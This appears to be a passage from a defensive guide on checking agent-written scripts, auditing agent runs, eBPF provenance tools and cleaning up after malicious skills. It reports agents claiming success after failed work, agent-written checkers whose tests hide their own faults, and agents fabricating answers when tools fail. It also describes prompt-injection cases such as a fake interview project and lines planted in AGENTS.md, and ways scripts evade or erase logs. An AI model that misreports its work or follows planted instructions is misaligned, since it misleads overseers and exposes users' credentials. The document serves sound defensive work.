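A reviewer can check a script by running an independent program that does the same job and comparing the results. For validate.py, a few lines that list the empty fields in the completed PDF are enough. They should ideally use a different PDF library, because two programs that share a library can share its mistakes. This second program should be tested too, especially if an agent wrote it. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 agent-written checkers that imposed conditions the task did not require. In eight of them, the agent's own tests used only solutions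 that met those conditions, so the tests could not expose the fault. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), false alarms made up 42 to 60 per cent of the failures of agent-written checking programs. For three of the four agents, most of the violations that the programs missed went undetected even on inputs known to reveal them.

A passing test and a confident message are weak evidence when they come from the agent that did the work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) looked at two sets of 300 coding requests that agents had failed. In 61.3 per cent of one set and 49.7 per cent of the other, the agent's last test run had passed and its closing message claimed success.

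The tester should also open the file the script produced. For fill_form.py, the tester should check that the completed PDF exists, its timestamp matches the run (a failed run can leave last week's file in place), it has the right number of pages, and each value matches the user's answers. This takes a minute or two per form and doesn't depend on what the script printed.

Often nobody knows the right answer in advance, but the tester may know a relationship that any right answer must satisfy. If a script is supposed to merge spreadsheets without dropping duplicates, the result should have as many rows as the originals combined. If the tester blanks one field in a form, validate.py's list of empty fields should gain that field and no others.

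*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes catching online services that ignore part of a request by checking whether related counts agree. Suppose a catalogue lists 120 liver samples, and an agent requests the number from patients over 60. The checking program also requests the number from patients aged 60 or under, and the two counts should add up to 120. If the service ignores the age condition, it returns 120 both times, and the sum of 240 reveals the error. The paper reports silent failures of some kind in 11 of 15 public research services, with counts up to 691 times too high.

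### What 20 rejected forms can show

Suppose validate.py rejects all 20 broken forms in a test, each for the right reason. If it would miss a share p of broken forms in real use, the chance that it catches all 20 is (1 − p)^20. If p were 10 per cent, that chance would be 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so a validator that misses one broken form in ten would get a perfect score about one time in eight.

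To find the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set the chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so 1 − p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861 and p ≈ 0.139.

If a script rejects all 20 incomplete forms in a test, it may still miss up to about 14 per cent of incomplete forms, at 95 per cent confidence. If it misses one of the 20, that limit rises to about 22 per cent. In an office that processes 1,000 forms a year, 100 of them incomplete, a 14 per cent miss rate means 14 incomplete forms could go out marked as valid. To bring the limit below 5 per cent, the script must reject 59 out of 59 incomplete forms, and to bring it below 1 per cent, 299 out of 299.

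The calculation assumes that the test forms are like a random sample of the broken forms people will really submit. Suppose the script checks only the first page and all 20 test forms are one page long. It gets a perfect score, but if 30 per cent of real errors are on later pages, it misses all of those, which is more than twice the calculated limit. The best source of test forms is a folder of incomplete ones that staff have caught in the past, with personal details replaced. The forms also have to differ, because an ordinary script gives the same answer to the same form every time, so 20 copies count as one test.

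The calculation applies only to honest errors. A hostile author can write a script that checks forms perfectly and also does something else, so correct output doesn't rule out harmful behaviour. Any new version of the script or its libraries needs a new set of tests.

### What to do with a failed check

A check helps only if something happens when it fails. Dip and colleagues tried several responses to a failed check with seven openly available models. In their tasks, the service ignored or misread a condition and returned a normal-looking count.

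| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The agent gets a warning | 70.1% |
| The agent gets a warning and may answer that it cannot determine the count | 18.2% |
| The controlling program withholds the count | 1.7% |

Allowing models to answer "cannot be determined" helped some much more than others, and the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59 per cent. Withholding the count kept that share at or below 4 per cent for every model. Wrong answers fell because the agents declined to answer, as they seldom found the right count another way. When a quarter of the tasks had a fault, agents with the check answered 67 per cent of all the tasks, and 3.3 per cent of those answers were wrong, compared with 24.6 per cent without the check.

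Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested a monitor that sent the agent corrections but did not block it. Confident wrong answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent, so corrections can help even when the decision stays with the agent. The study did not test withholding results. Dip and colleagues compared withholding with a warning, and their figures favour leaving the decision to the controlling program if the check is reliable enough.

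For the form-filling skill, the controlling program would run the independent check after validate.py and withhold the message "Validation passed" if the two results disagree. It should not just search the output for the word "passed". *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) gives the example of a program that accepts any text containing "tests: pass", which a script can print without running any tests.

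### What a transcript leaves out

Even thorough tests of a script's output show little about what else the script did, and someone may ask about that weeks later. Auditors usually look in the transcript. The table compares what they would find there about one run of validate.py with what a sufficient record would contain.

| Question | Transcript | Sufficient record |
|---|---|---|
| What command ran, with what arguments? | The full command, including the form's name | The same, with a time and an identifier |
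| What did the script print? | "Validation passed" (long output may be cut) | The same |
| Which version of the code ran? | Only the file's name | A hash of every file that ran, and a saved copy |
| Which libraries did it load? | Nothing | The exact version and hash of each |
| What other programs did it start? | Nothing | A process tree, showing which program started which |
| Which files did it touch? | Only those named in the command or output | Every file it read, wrote or deleted |
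| Where did it connect? | Nothing, unless a sandbox reported a refusal | The address, the time and the amount of data sent |

The hash has to come from the script file as it was when it ran, because a hash from the day of approval shows only what should have run. A saved copy of the code matters too, because nobody can turn a hash back into code, and a program that the script downloaded may no longer be online by the time the audit starts.

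Each system event also needs a link to the agent command that caused it. If two agents are working on the same machine, a chronological list of connections doesn't show which agent made an upload. Claude Code gives each tool call an identifier and passes it to hooks, so the hook that compares a skill's hashes before a run could log the hashes with that identifier.

A script must not be able to change the record of what it did. A script that runs with the user's own rights can usually edit or delete a transcript stored in the user's home folder. The safest arrangement is to send each event to another machine as it happens, through an account that can add entries but not remove them. An administrator can also set an alert for when a machine stops sending events.

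The team has to keep its records for longer than a malicious skill is likely to go unnoticed. Zenity Labs found the Paperclip look-alikes three weeks after the attacker added the harmful setup guide, so a team that kept records for only two weeks would by then have lost those of the earliest runs.

An auditor also needs something to compare the record with. Li and colleagues point out that logging an agent's actions isn't enough when the harm lies in which files it read and where it sent them. The auditor can compare the record with the notes from the manual review, which can also be used to set up a sandbox.

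### What agent products log

Claude Code can send events to a company's own log server, but the entries contain little detail by default. Anthropic's monitoring guide describes several levels of detail, each with its own setting.

| What the administrator turns on | What the log gains |
|---|---|
| Basic telemetry | The tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and the size of its input and output |
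| OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS | The full command, error messages, and the names of outside skills, which otherwise appear as "custom_skill" |
| OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT, with tracing (a beta feature) | The printed output of successful commands, up to 60 KB by default |

With all logging options on, the log is close to a transcript, but the fields that Anthropic lists for commands and skills do not include a hash of the script, the programs it started or the connections it made. Claude Code calculates the plugin_id_hash field from the names of the plugin and its marketplace, so the hash stays the same when someone replaces the plugin's code.

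Anthropic lets administrators set the log server's address so that users can't change it. Project settings cannot turn logging on or change where the logs go, but they can turn logging off unless the administrator has set the same option. Claude Code keeps its logging settings out of the environment of the programs it starts, so a bundled script doesn't automatically receive the log server's address or login details. It deletes old transcripts from the user's machine after a period that the user or administrator can change.

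OpenAI's Codex can export the user's requests, approval decisions, tool results and its network proxy's decisions to allow or refuse a connection. The proxy decisions give an auditor more than Claude Code's listed fields do, though only for traffic that goes through the proxy. OpenAI (2026) describes how its security team combines these logs with ordinary security software on employees' computers. The security software reports that a program started or a file changed, and the Codex logs help explain what the user and the agent were trying to do. A second AI agent reads both and passes its analysis to the security team.

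An agent's skill audit log can miss a serious data leak. The security company Mitiga found that an entire codebase could leave a computer through a skill while the log stayed empty.

### Tools that record system events

Several research tools try to trace system events to the agent that caused them. They use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checked programs inside the kernel, where they can observe every program on the machine.

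*AgentSight* (2025) captures the messages between an agent and its model alongside the system's activity. It links the two by checking whether the agent started the program, whether the event came just after a model's reply, and whether the file names and addresses match. These checks should be enough to link the upload in validate.py to the agent's messages, because it happens within a second or so of the agent's command, in a program the agent started.

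Tracing actions through the process tree fails when a script arranges for something to happen later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a script that sets up an hourly task. An hour later the operating system's scheduler runs the task, the agent may no longer be running, and nothing in the process tree leads back to it. AgentLoupe therefore attaches a label to each exchange with the model. A program inherits the label from the program that started it, a file gets it from the program that wrote it, and any program that later opens the file gets it too. In a test, this traced a connection made by the scheduled task back to the original request.

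AgentLoupe made three tasks take between 4.5 and 8 per cent longer. Bao and colleagues tried it on two attacks and haven't measured how often it links unrelated events or misses real links. AgentLoupe labels files on disk but doesn't record their contents, so a team would still need to add hashes.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks programs and files in a similar way, with an overhead of 0.2 to 3.5 per cent. It doesn't read the model's messages or record network connections, so for validate.py it would show that the script opened the completed form but would miss the upload. It also links a program to the agent whenever one of its child programs was linked, so it misses fewer real links but adds some false ones.

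Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control the kernel. A script that gains administrator rights may be able to switch off any recorder on the same machine, so these tools work best when the agent runs under an ordinary account and the recorder sends events straight to another computer. Teams on macOS or Windows need different software. General security monitoring can provide much of the same information, but it doesn't link events to a particular command.

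### After a bad package turns up

Deleting the skill's folder stops the agent from using the skill again, but everything its scripts have already done remains.

| What survives deletion | How it can still do harm |
|---|---|
| Stolen passwords and keys | The thief can use them from any computer |
| Lines added to AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The agent loads them as standing instructions in every session |
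| Changed agent settings | A hook can run a command, and a changed server address can redirect the agent's traffic |
| Scheduled tasks and background programs | The operating system runs them without the agent |
| Other copies of the skill | Another agent or a colleague can load them |

The order of the clean-up matters, because some steps destroy information that others need.

1. Isolate the machine. The team stops the agent and disconnects the computer from the network, but leaves it switched on if someone is going to examine the programs still running, since a shutdown erases them from memory. Isolation comes before new passwords because a malicious program that is still active could steal those too.

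2. Preserve the records. Before deleting anything, the team copies the skill's folder, its libraries, the transcripts and the system logs to another machine, and pauses any automatic deletion of old transcripts. The team will need the original script to find out what it looked for and which addresses to search for elsewhere.

3. Replace credentials. Working from a clean computer, the team cancels each old password or key and issues a new one. A complete file record shows which credential files the script opened, which may keep the list short. Without one, the team should assume that the thief has every credential the script could reach. Keys in environment variables, which a file record doesn't cover, belong on the list in either case. The team should then check each service's own logs for use of the old keys since the day of installation. In an attack described in Mitiga's *The Take-Home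 Test* (2026), hidden instructions in a fake job-interview project led a coding agent to collect cloud credentials and send out data in under two minutes. The thief also got a long-lived key for an automated build system, which still worked after the victim had cleaned the workstation.

4. Inspect the instruction files and settings. AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md can exist both in a project and in the user's home folder, and the team should compare each with a copy from before the installation. One of Bao and colleagues' tests shows why. In one session an agent wrote a line into AGENTS.md that linked an ordinary request to a system command, and a separate session later ran the command when a user made such a request. A person should do the inspection, or an agent on a clean machine, because an agent on the affected one would load the planted lines as instructions when it starts.

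The settings to check include hooks, connections to tool servers, saved permissions and the address the agent sends its requests to. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code, since repaired, that let a project's settings change this address and send the user's login tokens to an attacker before any notice appeared. They recommend recording checksums of instruction and settings files in advance, which makes a planted change easy to spot.

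5. Look for scheduled tasks and programs that start with the computer. If the script ran with the user's full rights and there is no reliable record of what it did, reinstalling the operating system is safer than trying to find every change. The team should restore documents from a backup made before the installation and put the instruction files through the same inspection as before.

6. Find the copies. The team's withdrawal list shows which machines have the skill, but planted instructions need a search of their own. Teams often store a project's AGENTS.md with its code, so if a script altered the file and someone saved the change to the shared repository, every colleague who downloaded the project afterwards has the altered file, including people who never installed the skill.
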